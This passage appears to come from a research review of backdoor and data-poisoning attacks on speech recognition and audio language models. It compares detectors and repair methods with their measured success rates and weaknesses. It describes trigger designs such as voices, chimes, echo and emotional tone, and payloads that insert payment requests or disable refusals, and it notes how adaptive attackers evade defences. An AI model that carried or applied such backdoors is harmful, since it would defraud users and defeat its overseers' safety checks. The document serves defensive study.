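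Moderate noise or echo does not remove a trigger that is a person's voice, because the voice remains recognisable. A defender has to change the voice itself. Krčo and colleagues tried two voice anonymisation methods, which alter recordings to prevent anyone from matching them to the original speaker. McAdams shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN recognises the words and generates a new recording of them in a different voice.

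| Model and target | Attack success after McAdams | Attack success after ASR-BN |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 12.9% | 0.0% |

In another of the researchers' tests, backdoors for the same speakers and models succeeded 41.8% to 66.4% of the time without anonymisation. McAdams probably does worse because it leaves some of the speaker's habits in the recording. However, an attacker who prepared for anonymisation largely restored the backdoor against both methods.

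Anonymisation also has practical drawbacks. A bank that verifies callers by voice would have to use the original recording. An audio language model would lose some of the speaker information that is missing from a transcript. A company that trusts the recogniser inside ASR-BN might do better to use that recogniser's transcript instead of the suspect model.

### Detecting first and cleaning afterwards

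Cleaning every recording is wasteful if almost none contain a trigger. In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv clean only the recordings that a detector has flagged. They first published the method at a conference in 2024 and posted the paper again in 2026.

Their detector adapts STRIP, a method from image recognition. It mixes the incoming recording with many other sounds and runs the model on each mixture. If the recording is clean, the added sounds confuse the model and its answers vary. If it contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label. Write $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the model gives label $i$ for mixture number $n$. The detector computes the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over $N$ mixtures:

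$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

With ten possible words, $H$ is about 3.3 if the model gives all ten equal probability every time, and 0 if it always gives one word all the probability. The detector flags recordings with an unusually low $H$. Xin and Lv's main change to STRIP was to scale the loudness of each added sound to that of the recording. STRIP adds sounds regardless of the recording's volume, so a quiet recording gets relatively more interference than a loud one.

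The cleaning step applies a mask to a spectrogram. The mask is 1 in each cell where the speech power $P_s$ is greater than the trigger sound's power $P_t$, and 0 in all other cells.

When the system is in use, the defender has only the mixture of speech and trigger, so a small network learns to predict the mask from that mixture. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask silences the cells marked 0, and software converts the result back into sound.

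Xin and Lv tested this on two small networks and two tasks, recognising ten commands and recognising ten spoken digits. They poisoned 1% of the training data. The table gives the lowest and highest results over the four combinations of network and task.

| Trigger | Missed by the detector at 1% false alarms | Attack success after cleaning | Correct word after cleaning | Accuracy lost if the recording was clean (points) |
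|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% to 5.9% | 0.8% to 2.9% | 61.1% to 87.0% | 14.1 to 36.5 |
| Environmental noise | 0% to 16.1% | 0.4% to 6.5% | 86.4% to 93.3% | 5.9 to 10.6 |
| 6 kHz pulse | 0.7% to 10.0% | 1.1% to 9.4% | 91.3% to 95.2% | 0.6 to 9.1 |

Cleaning stopped nearly all the attacks it was applied to, so the main weakness is the detector. In the worst case, the detector missed 16.1% of triggered recordings, which went through uncleaned, and the overall attack success rate would be about 17%. Raising the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 5% reduced the misses in that case to 6.5%.

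Random noise was the easiest trigger to detect but the hardest to clean up, because it covers the whole spectrogram and the mask has to remove a lot of speech along with it. For the same reason, accuracy on falsely flagged recordings fell most when the network had learned to remove random noise.

Xin and Lv call the 6 kHz pulse ultrasonic and inaudible, but 6 kHz is well within human hearing. The test therefore shows that the method can remove a narrow tone, but it does not show whether the method works on ultrasound. All three triggers were sounds added to the speech. A mask cannot separate speech from an accent or a change of pace, because both occupy the same cells.

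### How STEP detects a trigger

Wang and colleagues designed STEP to find triggers of both kinds. It uses only a model's output label, whereas STRIP also needs the probabilities. A company could therefore run STEP on a rented model that it cannot inspect.

Suppose a bank's speaker-recognition network has a backdoor that makes it answer "Alice" whenever a door chime sounds. Bob calls, the chime sounds, and the network answers "Alice". STEP first mixes the recording $x$ with a clean recording of somebody else:

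$$\tilde{x} = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{rand}}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the other recording louder. If Bob's recording had no trigger, the label would often change as the other voice became stronger. With the chime, the network may go on answering "Alice" whoever else is talking. STEP uses three values of $\alpha$ and five random recordings for each. For each value $\alpha_k$, it calculates the share of mixtures that change the label:

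$$b_k(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\alpha_k x + (1-\alpha_k)x_{\text{rand}}^{(n)}) \ne f(x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

STEP then distorts the original recording in 11 mild ways, such as adding noise or echo, reducing echo, filtering, changing the sampling rate and changing the speed. None of these should make Bob sound like somebody else, so the label of a clean recording should rarely change. A delicate trigger is different. If the backdoor reacts to the echo of one particular room, adding another echo may spoil it, and the answer changes from "Alice" back to "Bob". For each distortion $d_j$, STEP records

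$$p_j(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[f(d_j(x)) \ne f(x)\big].$$

The recording now has two profiles, one with three numbers from mixing and one with 11 numbers from distortion. STEP checks each type of profile with a separate, simple one-class detector, which is trained only on clean recordings and gives unusual profiles a higher score. The defender therefore doesn't need any examples of an attack.

After putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, STEP combines them:

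$$s(x) = (1-\beta)\,s_P(x) + \beta\,s_B(x), \qquad \beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}.$$

Here $s_B$ is the mixing score, $s_P$ is the distortion score, and $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are their variances on clean recordings. The score that varies less gets more weight. For example, if the variances were 0.01 for mixing and 0.03 for distortion, $\beta$ would be 0.75. STEP flags the recording if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean recordings.

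### Results by trigger

Wang and colleagues tested STEP on the seven attacks they had reproduced, using a network that distinguishes 251 speakers. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random triggered recording above a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

| Trigger | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate | STRIP, AUROC | STRIP, equal error rate |
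|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% | 0.51% | 99.97% | 0.77% |
| Environmental sound | 99.85% | 0.31% | 100% | 0.12% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 100% | 0.06% | 99.97% | 0.52% |
| Raised pitch and masked sound | 97.34% | 8.47% | 91.61% | 14.51% |
| Audio effect | 94.96% | 8.13% | 88.42% | 18.97% |
| Emotional tone | 97.65% | 6.78% | 76.56% | 29.67% |
| Room acoustics | 95.67% | 7.53% | 76.23% | 30.19% |
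| Average | 97.92% | 4.54% | 90.39% | 13.54% |

STRIP was already excellent at detecting the three added sounds, so STEP could hardly improve on it there. STEP did better on the other four triggers, which change the speech itself. Mixing in another person's speech disrupts many of these triggers, so a detector that looks only for labels that stay the same after mixing misses them.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by running each half of STEP alone. With mixing only, the AUROC was 99.84% for the steady tone but 56.61% for emotional tone and 58.13% for room acoustics, both close to chance. With distortion only, it was 89.52% for the steady tone, 94.37% for emotional tone and 94.04% for room acoustics. For the last two triggers, distortion alone had slightly lower equal error rates (6.60% and 6.56%) than the full detector.

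STEP also worked on other models without new settings, although it needed clean recordings for each one to learn what was normal. The equal error rate was 3.59% on a different speaker-recognition network and 4.4% when the original type of network was used to recognise commands. It rose to 10.6% and 11.7% on two other command-recognition networks. In a test of speaker verification, which is closer to what a bank uses, the rate was 1.2%, but that test used only one trigger, equivalent to a steady tone, the kind STEP detects best.

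### Why three other detectors failed

Wang and colleagues also tested three detectors originally developed for images. One of them, SCALE-UP, turns up the volume of a recording and checks whether the label stays the same. Its average AUROC was 50.01%, about the same as chance. Many audio models first adjust each recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change and would also cancel a volume trigger. On the verification model, which did not make this adjustment, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%.

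NEO replaces random tenth-of-a-second segments of the recording with noise. It can expose a trigger confined to one place, because covering it restores the correct label. NEO averaged 49.56%. Wang and colleagues explain that the audio effect, the emotional tone and the room echo affect the whole recording, so no single segment contains them. This doesn't explain why NEO also failed on the environmental sound, but a sound much longer than a tenth of a second would also mostly remain after the masking.

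TeCo applies five types of distortion at five strengths and checks for suspicious patterns in how the labels change. Its average AUROC was 22.82%, and for room acoustics it was only 4.77%. A score that far below 50% means the detector separates triggered from clean inputs but labels them the wrong way round. Reversing its decisions would raise the AUROC for room acoustics to 95.23%, but would lower it for the "ultrasonic" tone from 85.36% to 14.64%. A defender doesn't know in advance which trigger to expect, and so can't know whether to reverse them.

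The researchers say that TeCo's distortions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers. But they also say that TeCo looks for labels that are unusually stable under distortion, so this difference should have helped it. The reason for the reversal is unclear.

### What the tests of STEP leave open

In a small playback trial, STEP flagged every recording in which the trigger had worked. However, the 180 recordings were not independent, because they came from only 60 originals, with one copy of each from each of three phones. Even 60 independent successes would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

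A more serious gap is that they don't report a false alarm rate for clean speech played in the same room. A detector that flagged everything would also catch every attack. Playback adds noise and echo, so clean recordings could look unusual to a detector that learned what was normal from audio files.

All the main tests of STEP used backdoors trained with 20% poisoned data. A network trained on that many poisoned examples may react to the trigger more strongly than one trained with 1%, and a stronger reaction is easier to detect by mixing. Results at lower poisoning rates would be useful.

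Checking each recording takes 26 extra runs of the model, 11 for the distortions and 15 for the mixtures. The company can do these runs at the same time, so customers wouldn't have to wait 26 times as long, but it still has to pay for them all. The computing costs little for a small speaker-recognition network but a lot for a large audio language model that answers every turn of a conversation.

Wang and colleagues discuss but did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such an attacker faces conflicting demands, because a trigger has to be present throughout the recording to survive distortion, and that tends to make it dominate when mixed with other speech. They leave this question to future work.

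A person's voice, used as a trigger, may be an exception to the argument behind STEP. The voice survives mild distortion but is lost when somebody else's speech becomes loud enough. Ordinary clean recordings behave the same way, and STEP treats that behavior as normal. The backdoor that Krčo and colleagues planted might therefore have a normal profile, but nobody has tested STEP on it.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

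An equal error rate of 4.54% sounds low, but its practical meaning depends on how often triggers occur. Suppose a voice service receives 10,000 commands and one contains a trigger. At the threshold where both errors are 4.54%, the expected numbers are

$$9{,}999 \times 0.0454 \approx 454 \text{ false alarms}, \qquad 1 \times 0.9546 \approx 0.95 \text{ detections}.$$

The detector would raise about 454 false alarms for every correct detection, so only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. The AUROC of 97.92% doesn't reflect this because it compares triggered and clean recordings in pairs, as though they were equally common.

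For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 clean commands. A defender can raise the threshold to reach that rate, but will then miss more attacks. Wang and colleagues don't report how many STEP would miss at such a low rate. To measure the rate, a tester would need about 105,000 clean recordings to see even ten false alarms.

A defender also cannot readily choose the threshold that gives the equal error rate, because finding it requires triggered recordings and it differs from one trigger to another. A real defender has only clean recordings and has to set one threshold for every possible attack.

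Whether 454 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the agent responds to them. If each one blocks a payment, the service will annoy hundreds of customers for every attack it stops. If the agent only asks "Did you want to pay the second invoice?", a question after 4.5% of commands may be tolerable. But in a call with ten commands, the chance of at least one unnecessary question would be about 37% if the errors were independent.

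Repeated alarms are stronger evidence. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 10,700 sets of three clean commands, again assuming independence. But a customer with an unusual voice or a noisy phone line might set off the detector every time, so a company would need to compare the alarms with that customer's earlier calls.

Rare attacks also cause a problem for SpeechGuard, whose cleaning network was trained on 100 triggered recordings that the detector had caught. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, a service would need at least a million commands to collect that many. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would also flag about 10,000 clean recordings, which somebody would have to separate from the real attacks. Xin and Lv trained the network on recordings they knew to be triggered, so their results don't reflect this difficulty.

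### When the output is free text

STEP counts changed labels, but a transcription model outputs a sentence instead of a label, and a harmless distortion can change a word or two. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the transcripts are before and after the distortion, for example by the share of characters that differ. They haven't tested this.

Comparing transcripts made before and after mild distortion could reveal a long payload. Suppose a chime makes a bank's front end write "Pay the plumber on Friday and also pay the second invoice". If the distortion spoils the trigger, the last six of the 11 words disappear, far more than a good transcription model would normally lose. The comparison would work badly for a payload that only adds "not", because one changed word looks like an ordinary error.

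Mixing is harder to adapt because the transcript may change almost completely when two people talk at once, whether or not there is a trigger. A detector would have to look for words that appear in the transcript of every mixture, such as a request for the same payment whoever is speaking.

*Safety in Embodied AI* describes two other transcript checks, which researchers developed against adversarial attacks on unpoisoned models. One transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. This might expose a backdoor that adds a payment request to the end of everything a certain person says, since the request would also appear at the end of the partial transcript. It would probably miss a car horn that the model transcribes as "shut down", because the horn would produce the same words in both transcripts. The other check compares transcripts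 from several models, which would help if at least one model is clean.

An audio language model poses a further difficulty, because it can give the same answer in different words. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they adapted WaveGuard, a detector that relies on changes in the characters of a transcript, to hidden instructions. They compared the model's predictions for the next word instead. If $P$ is the set of predictions for the original recording and $P_m$ the set after hiding or degrading some of the sound, their measure is

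$$D = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_m) + \mathrm{KL}(P_m\,\|\,P),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It was not a strong detector of hidden instructions, although hiding less of the sound worked better than hiding more. Nobody knows whether backdoors would be easier to find in this way, but the measure at least doesn't depend on exact wording.

Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, found a cheaper signal in a technique that many text models already use to run faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or pieces of words), and the large model checks them all at once. It keeps the tokens it agrees with and replaces the first one it rejects. If $q(x)$ is the draft's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ is the large model's, the chance of keeping a proposed token is

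$$a = \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}.$$

Suppose a sentence is complete and the draft model gives a 90% chance to a full stop and 10% to "and". If the large model gives the same probabilities, $a$ is 1. If a backdoor makes the large model give 95% to "and" and 5% to the full stop, $a$ is $0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15$. A clean draft model hasn't been trained to produce the attacker's payload, so the large model rejects more of its proposals. SpecGuard uses computation the service has already done, and raises an alarm when the share of proposals accepted in a response is unusual for clean traffic.

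The *SpecGuard* paper also proves a limit on how well an attacker can hide. Let $S$ be the attack success rate, $\delta$ the size of the change that a successful attack makes to the model's probabilities, and $m$ the normal mismatch between the two models, with $\delta$ and $m$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected fall in acceptance is at least

$$S\delta - 2m.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and $m = 0.1$, an attack that always works lowers acceptance by at least 0.7. One that works 30% of the time may lower it by as little as 0.07, so an attacker can hide the backdoor by making it less reliable. If the two models often disagree anyway, the formula may guarantee nothing because its result is negative, as it is with $m = 0.3$ and $S = 0.6$.

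The paper reports good detection of four kinds of backdoor in text models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its tests included adaptive attackers, such as one who adds harmless text after the payload to improve the average. Checking the early tokens separately helps against this attack.

SpecGuard has not been tested on speech, but the idea may suit transcription. The recording mostly determines the right words, so two good models should usually agree and $m$ should be small. The company would need a clean draft model that also takes in sound. If the draft reused the suspect model's encoder, a backdoor there could affect both models, and they might agree on the payload. The check would also have to run on the speech front end, because an unpoisoned agent downstream and its draft would both receive the altered transcript, and the alteration would not cause them to disagree. Even on the front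 end, a single added "not" might cause only one extra rejection in a long sentence.

### Detectors built for audio language models

Researchers have built several detectors specifically for audio language models, but mostly to catch jailbreaks or harmful content. One part of *AudioGuard* (2026) checks a recording for risky sounds and voices, such as a child's voice, while another transcribes the speech and checks the words. The system then allows or blocks the request according to the service's rules.

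Checking the words of a request with a separate transcription model might stop the backdoors that Lin and colleagues planted, even though the check doesn't look for triggers. In their attack, the user openly asks for something harmful and the trigger only switches off the model's refusal, so the check could still block the request if its own transcription model is clean. It would be much less useful against a fraudulent bank transfer, where the customer asks for something ordinary and the suspect model adds the payment request itself.

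*AEGIS* (2026) uses a simple classifier on the internal numbers at a middle layer of the audio language model to estimate whether a request is risky. If it is, the defence switches on small added modules in later layers that steer the model towards refusing. The classifier learns from harmful requests that got unsafe answers and harmless requests that got safe ones. If the model had a backdoor, the attacker would have helped to shape the internal numbers that the defence relies on.

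The attention check by Chen and colleagues comes closer to what an agent needs, but a backdoor might not draw the model's attention away from the user's request the way a hidden instruction does. If the trigger is the user's own voice, the recording that sets off the payload is also the user's request, so there is no second source to compare it with.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against jailbreaks on ten open models. It measured how many attacks each defence stopped, how often the defence made a model refuse harmless requests, and how much delay it added. It found that current defences make models more robust but less useful for ordinary requests. Tests of backdoor detectors on these models would need the same measurements, and would also need to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for a system where almost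 every caller is genuine.

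## Tests of repairing the model and screening its training data

Filters and detectors leave the backdoor in the model, so they have to work on every recording for as long as the model is in use. A company that has the model's weights can try to remove the backdoor instead, and one that trains its own model can screen its data for poisoned examples before training. The simplest repair, fine-tuning on clean data, removed a voice-triggered backdoor from Whisper but did not reliably remove one from an audio language model. Other repairs stopped only some triggers, and one ruined a model. Common methods for screening training data assume that poisoned examples stand out, but in a test on an audio language model they did not.

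### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Clean fine-tuning is further training of a suspect model on data believed to be unpoisoned. If $C$ is the clean data and $\eta$ sets the size of each step, training repeatedly changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{(x,y)\in C} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

No recording in $C$ contains the trigger, so no term in the sum penalises the payload. A weight that affects the output only when a door chime sounds has a gradient near zero on clean speech, so it keeps about the value the attacker gave it. Training removes the backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor shares with the model's normal work.

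Clean fine-tuning should therefore work better when it changes more of the model. It should work best if the clean data happens to include the trigger with correct labels, because the model is then trained to respond correctly when the trigger is present.

Developers who build on a ready-made encoder and freeze it can't count on clean training of the other parts to remove a backdoor. When Fortier and colleagues froze a poisoned encoder and trained the rest of an audio language model on clean data, the emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time.

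Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned two models backdoored with voice triggers on three sets of clean speech. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned a small speaker-recognition network that had learned their delay trigger, making 50 passes through 5% of the clean training data.

| Backdoored model | Clean training | Attack success afterwards | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxPopuli | 2.3% / 0.0% | 55.4% / 66.4% before |
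| Whisper-medium, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxCeleb without the target | 0.0% / 0.0% | 55.4% / 66.4% before |
| Whisper-medium, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxCeleb with the target | 0.0% / 0.0% | 55.4% / 66.4% before |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxPopuli | 19.2% / 45.7% | 41.8% / 50.9% before |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxCeleb without the target | 2.8% / 30.2% | 41.8% / 50.9% before |
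| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, voice of Patel / Watts | VoxCeleb with the target | 0.0% / 0.0% | 41.8% / 50.9% before |
| Small speaker network, LibriSpeech | 5% of the training data | slightly lower | 99.7% before |
| Small speaker network, VoxCeleb1 | 5% of the training data | almost unchanged | 94.7% before |

Adding correctly transcribed speech from the target to the clean data removed the backdoor in all four cases. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but may be able to guess whose voice an attacker would choose. A company, for example, could add recordings of its executives at little cost. This wouldn't help a bank if the attacker had chosen one of its million customers.

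Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in the transcription model than in Qwen, the audio language model. Fine-tuning on VoxPopuli lowered the attack's average success rate on Qwen only from about 46% to 32%. The payload was the same in both models, so it doesn't explain the difference. Qwen is larger, and the same amount of training may have changed it less, but Krčo and colleagues didn't test that.

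This comparison covers only one model of each kind and two speakers, and the results differed a lot between the speakers. On VoxCeleb without the target, Qwen lost nearly all of the backdoor for Patel but kept more than half for Watts. Audio language models may not always be harder to repair. The one that Fortier and colleagues built lost its transcription backdoor even with the poisoned encoder frozen, while the siren backdoor that Yun and colleagues put in public encoders survived ordinary fine-tuning for transcription.

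An adaptive attacker might also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Krčo and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker against voice anonymisation but not against fine-tuning. They also cite work on text models in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger, so a routine repair would switch on the bad behaviour.

### Removing or restraining the neurons responsible

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons from the model. Fine-Pruning, a method from image recognition, runs clean examples through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and then fine-tunes the rest. It assumes that the backdoor uses separate neurons that stay inactive unless the trigger is present.

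Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, checked how separate the neurons are. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured two changes. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on clean recordings and $L_{\text{trig}}$ is the error in producing the payload for triggered ones, then for neuron $j$

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = L_{\text{clean}}(\text{without } j) - L_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{trig}} = L_{\text{trig}}(\text{without } j) - L_{\text{trig}}.$$

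A neuron with a positive $\Delta_{\text{trig}}$ helps the backdoor. If its $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is also positive, it helps with normal speech too, and deleting it damages both. The network had neurons like this, which explains why removing the backdoor can harm performance on normal speech. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure $\Delta_{\text{trig}}$, and so can't use this test to find these neurons.

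On most of the 50 clean recordings examined, the neurons that helped the backdoor had larger gradients than those that helped only with normal speech. This suggests that backdoor neurons are active on ordinary speech. If they are, a method that deletes inactive neurons will tend to miss them. The result also means that my picture of a weight used only for the trigger is too simple for these networks.

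Zhou and colleagues therefore fine-tune on clean data with a penalty on large gradients:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\big\rVert_2.$$

Minimising this objective exactly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights. The method approximates it by computing the gradient twice, once at the current weights ($g_1$) and once after a small trial step in the direction that raises the error fastest ($g_2$). The actual weight update then uses the mixture $(1-\alpha)g_1 + \alpha g_2$, so each step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

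They compared the penalty with Fine-Pruning on five networks that recognise ten spoken words. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 5% of the clean data. Each cell gives attack success, then accuracy on clean speech.

| Network (number of attacks averaged) | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (5) | 91.7% / 94.5% | 25.0% / 31.6% | 9.7% / 90.4% |
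| LSTM (5) | 94.9% / 94.8% | 79.6% / 70.9% | 10.9% / 87.1% |
| Small CNN (3) | 99.6% / 90.6% | 65.0% / 63.2% | 32.2% / 80.6% |
| KWT (2) | 96.0% / 91.3% | 20.2% / 71.5% | 16.6% / 84.3% |
| EAT (2) | 99.5% / 95.5% | 0.0% / 10.0% | 2.9% / 95.1% |

Fine-Pruning's perfect score on EAT doesn't show that the defense works, because the model's accuracy on ten words was 10%, no better than guessing. On ResNet, Fine-Pruning raised the FlowMur noise trigger's success rate from 62.6% to 86.2%. Xiong and colleagues found that pruning substantially weakened their delay trigger only when it also noticeably reduced normal accuracy.

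The gradient penalty did much better, though the guitar-effect trigger still worked 48.3% of the time on the small CNN. The main results don't include ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected the delay trigger, and Xiong and colleagues didn't try the penalty on it. All of these networks choose from a list of words or speakers, so the results give little evidence about models that write sentences.

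### Mixing in clean weights

If the attacker started from a public model, the defender may have a clean copy of the original. Fine-Mixing, a method developed for text models, keeps some of the suspect model's weights, takes the rest from the clean model, and fine-tunes the result on a small amount of clean data. This is meant to remove the backdoor while keeping the suspect model's useful new skills.

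Lin and colleagues tried it on the three audio language models they had trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Each cell below gives the share of triggered requests that got a harmful answer, then the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refused.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65.0% / 100% | 23.0% / 13.2% | 94.2% / 91.7% |
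| Emotion | 0.0% / 100% | 4.8% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 100% |
| Noise | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 92.8% / 92.6% |
| Accent | 9.6% / 100% | 12.2% / 1.1% | 79.6% / 100% |

After the repair, the emotion trigger, which had always worked before, no longer worked on Qwen2-Audio or MiniCPM-o, and neither model lost any normal refusals. On MiniCPM-o, however, the noise trigger's success rate rose from 86.0% to 92.8%.

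The mixed Qwen2.5-Omni model had low attack success rates because it hallucinated and gave irrelevant replies, neither answering harmful requests nor refusing them. The repair was therefore not a success, even though it would rank as the best of the three on attack success rate alone.

### Purifying a learned prompt

Hanif and colleagues had a smaller object to repair, because their backdoor is in a learned prompt and the model itself is clean. Their defence starts from the suspect prompt $p'$ and trains a new prompt $p$ on clean examples, with a reward for moving away from the old one:

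$$\min_p \; L_{\text{clean}}(p) - \lambda\,\lVert p - p'\rVert_2.$$

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second pushes the model away from its backdoored state even when its accuracy on clean data is already good. Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of the second term.

Purification cut average attack success across 11 datasets from 93.2% to 15.8% and raised average clean accuracy from 73.4% to 77.3%. Attack success fell to 8.3% or less on eight datasets, but remained at 28.8% on musical instruments, 52.6% on surveillance sounds and 70.2% on RAVDESS, which contains emotional speech and song. Attack success fell to zero on CREMA-D, the emotion dataset that Fortier and colleagues used. They had suggested that emotion backdoors survive clean training because several labels can seem plausible for one voice, but this result means that ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation.

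The defence barely changes average accuracy when the prompt is clean (from 76.20% to 76.14%), so a user can apply it without first checking for a backdoor. But Hanif and colleagues warn that purification could strengthen the backdoor if someone has poisoned the supposedly clean examples.

Purification used 16 clean examples per category, as many as the researchers used to train a prompt. A user with those examples could more easily discard the suspect prompt and train another, losing less than two points of accuracy. A prompt trained only on clean examples for the same total time reached 75.7% accuracy. Hanif and colleagues tested only one model, PENGI, and only on classification.

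### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor by trying to build a trigger for every label. For label $t$, it searches for a pattern $u$ and a mask $m$, as small as possible, that turn any clean input into $t$:

$$\min_{m,u}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot u),\, t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask determines where the pattern replaces the input. Making a network answer "Alice" normally takes a large change. If a backdoor provides a shortcut to "Alice", a small change should be enough, and the mask for that label will be unusually small. The method divides the distance between each mask's size and the median by the typical spread, and treats the label as suspicious if the result is above 2.

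Xiong and colleagues tested this search on their delay trigger in 2026. The attacker's chosen speaker scored 1.71, below the threshold, and several speakers the attacker had not chosen scored at least as high. The search may have missed the trigger because it looks for a small patch placed on top of a recording, and no such patch can shift the timing of frequencies throughout the recording as this trigger does.

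A long list of labels can also cause false alarms. If the mask sizes for 251 speakers who are not backdoor targets followed a bell curve, about six would look suspiciously small by chance. Transcription is even harder to test because the payload could be any sentence, so there is no list of labels to check.

### Looking for poisoned examples

A company that trains its own model can try to remove poisoned recordings and retrain it. Two methods for finding these recordings, spectral signatures and activation clustering, begin by training a model on the suspect data and collecting its internal activations for all the recordings that share a label. Both methods assume that the activations for poisoned recordings will differ from those for clean ones. For example, an angry voice and a fearful voice with a click may both be labeled "angry", but the model classifies the first by the voice and the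 second by the click.

Let $h_i$ be the internal numbers for recording $i$, $\bar h$ their average, and $v$ the direction in which they vary most. Spectral signatures gives each recording the score

$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

and discards the highest scorers. Activation clustering instead sorts the recordings into two groups by similarity, in the hope that one contains the poison.

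Both can fail if another difference between the recordings adds more variance than the poison does. If a share $p$ of the recordings has an average at distance $d$ from the average of the rest, the difference between the two groups adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the total variance. If half the recordings are of men and half are of women, and their averages are a distance $g$ apart, the speakers' sex adds $g^2/4$. With 4.8% of the recordings poisoned, the poison adds more variance than the speakers' sex only when $d$ is more than about $2.3g$.

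Fortier and colleagues found this problem when they tried activation clustering on their four attacks. For the transcription attack, they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones. Splitting the recordings into two clusters didn't isolate the poisoned ones in any of the attacks, and in three of them the recordings divided by the speaker's sex. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned. Deleting it would have removed nearly two clean recordings for every poisoned one, and most of the men's voices in that age group.

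With four clusters, one isolated the poisoned recordings in every attack. But the researchers settled on four by trial and error, and they knew which recordings were poisoned. A defender would have to guess which cluster held the poisoned recordings. In the emotion test, 84% of one cluster consisted of people saying "It's eleven o'clock", which might look just as suspicious as the poisoned cluster.

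Fortier and colleagues didn't test spectral signatures, which would probably have the same problem. Either method may work better on a model with only one task, such as the small speaker-recognition network in which Ye and colleagues saw poisoned recordings form a separate cluster. Fortier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers deliberately removed this kind of separation.

For some payloads, checking the labels may be easier than examining the model. A trusted transcription model could transcribe every training recording, and a person could listen to those where the transcript and label disagree. That should expose a label such as "I am hacked", but a single added "not" would look like an ordinary error. Emotion labels are harder to check, since even the unpoisoned systems Fortier and colleagues built got at least 38% of them wrong. For Lin and colleagues' attack, a text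 filter could look for training examples in which the model answers a harmful request. These studies didn't test such checks.

### Watching the training loss

The training loss is the model's average error as it learns, and developers usually watch it anyway. Lin and colleagues based their conclusion that poisoning hardly changes it on the gap between poisoned and clean runs. At each step $t$ they computed

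$$D(t) = L_{\text{poisoned}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t),$$

then reported its variance, which was between 0.003 and 0.030, and the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean.

These two measures show how steady the gap was, not how large, but combining them gives the average gap. For MiniCPM-o with the noise trigger, the standard deviation was 0.15 and the ratio was −0.12, which implies that the poisoned run's loss was about 1.26 lower on average. For the same model with the volume trigger, the gap was only about 0.03. The evidence that loss hardly changes is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests, at least for some triggers.

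Monitoring the loss is still a weak way to detect poisoning. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and trigger, the poisoned run had a lower average loss than the clean run, which a developer would take as a sign that training had gone well.

### Checking where data and models came from

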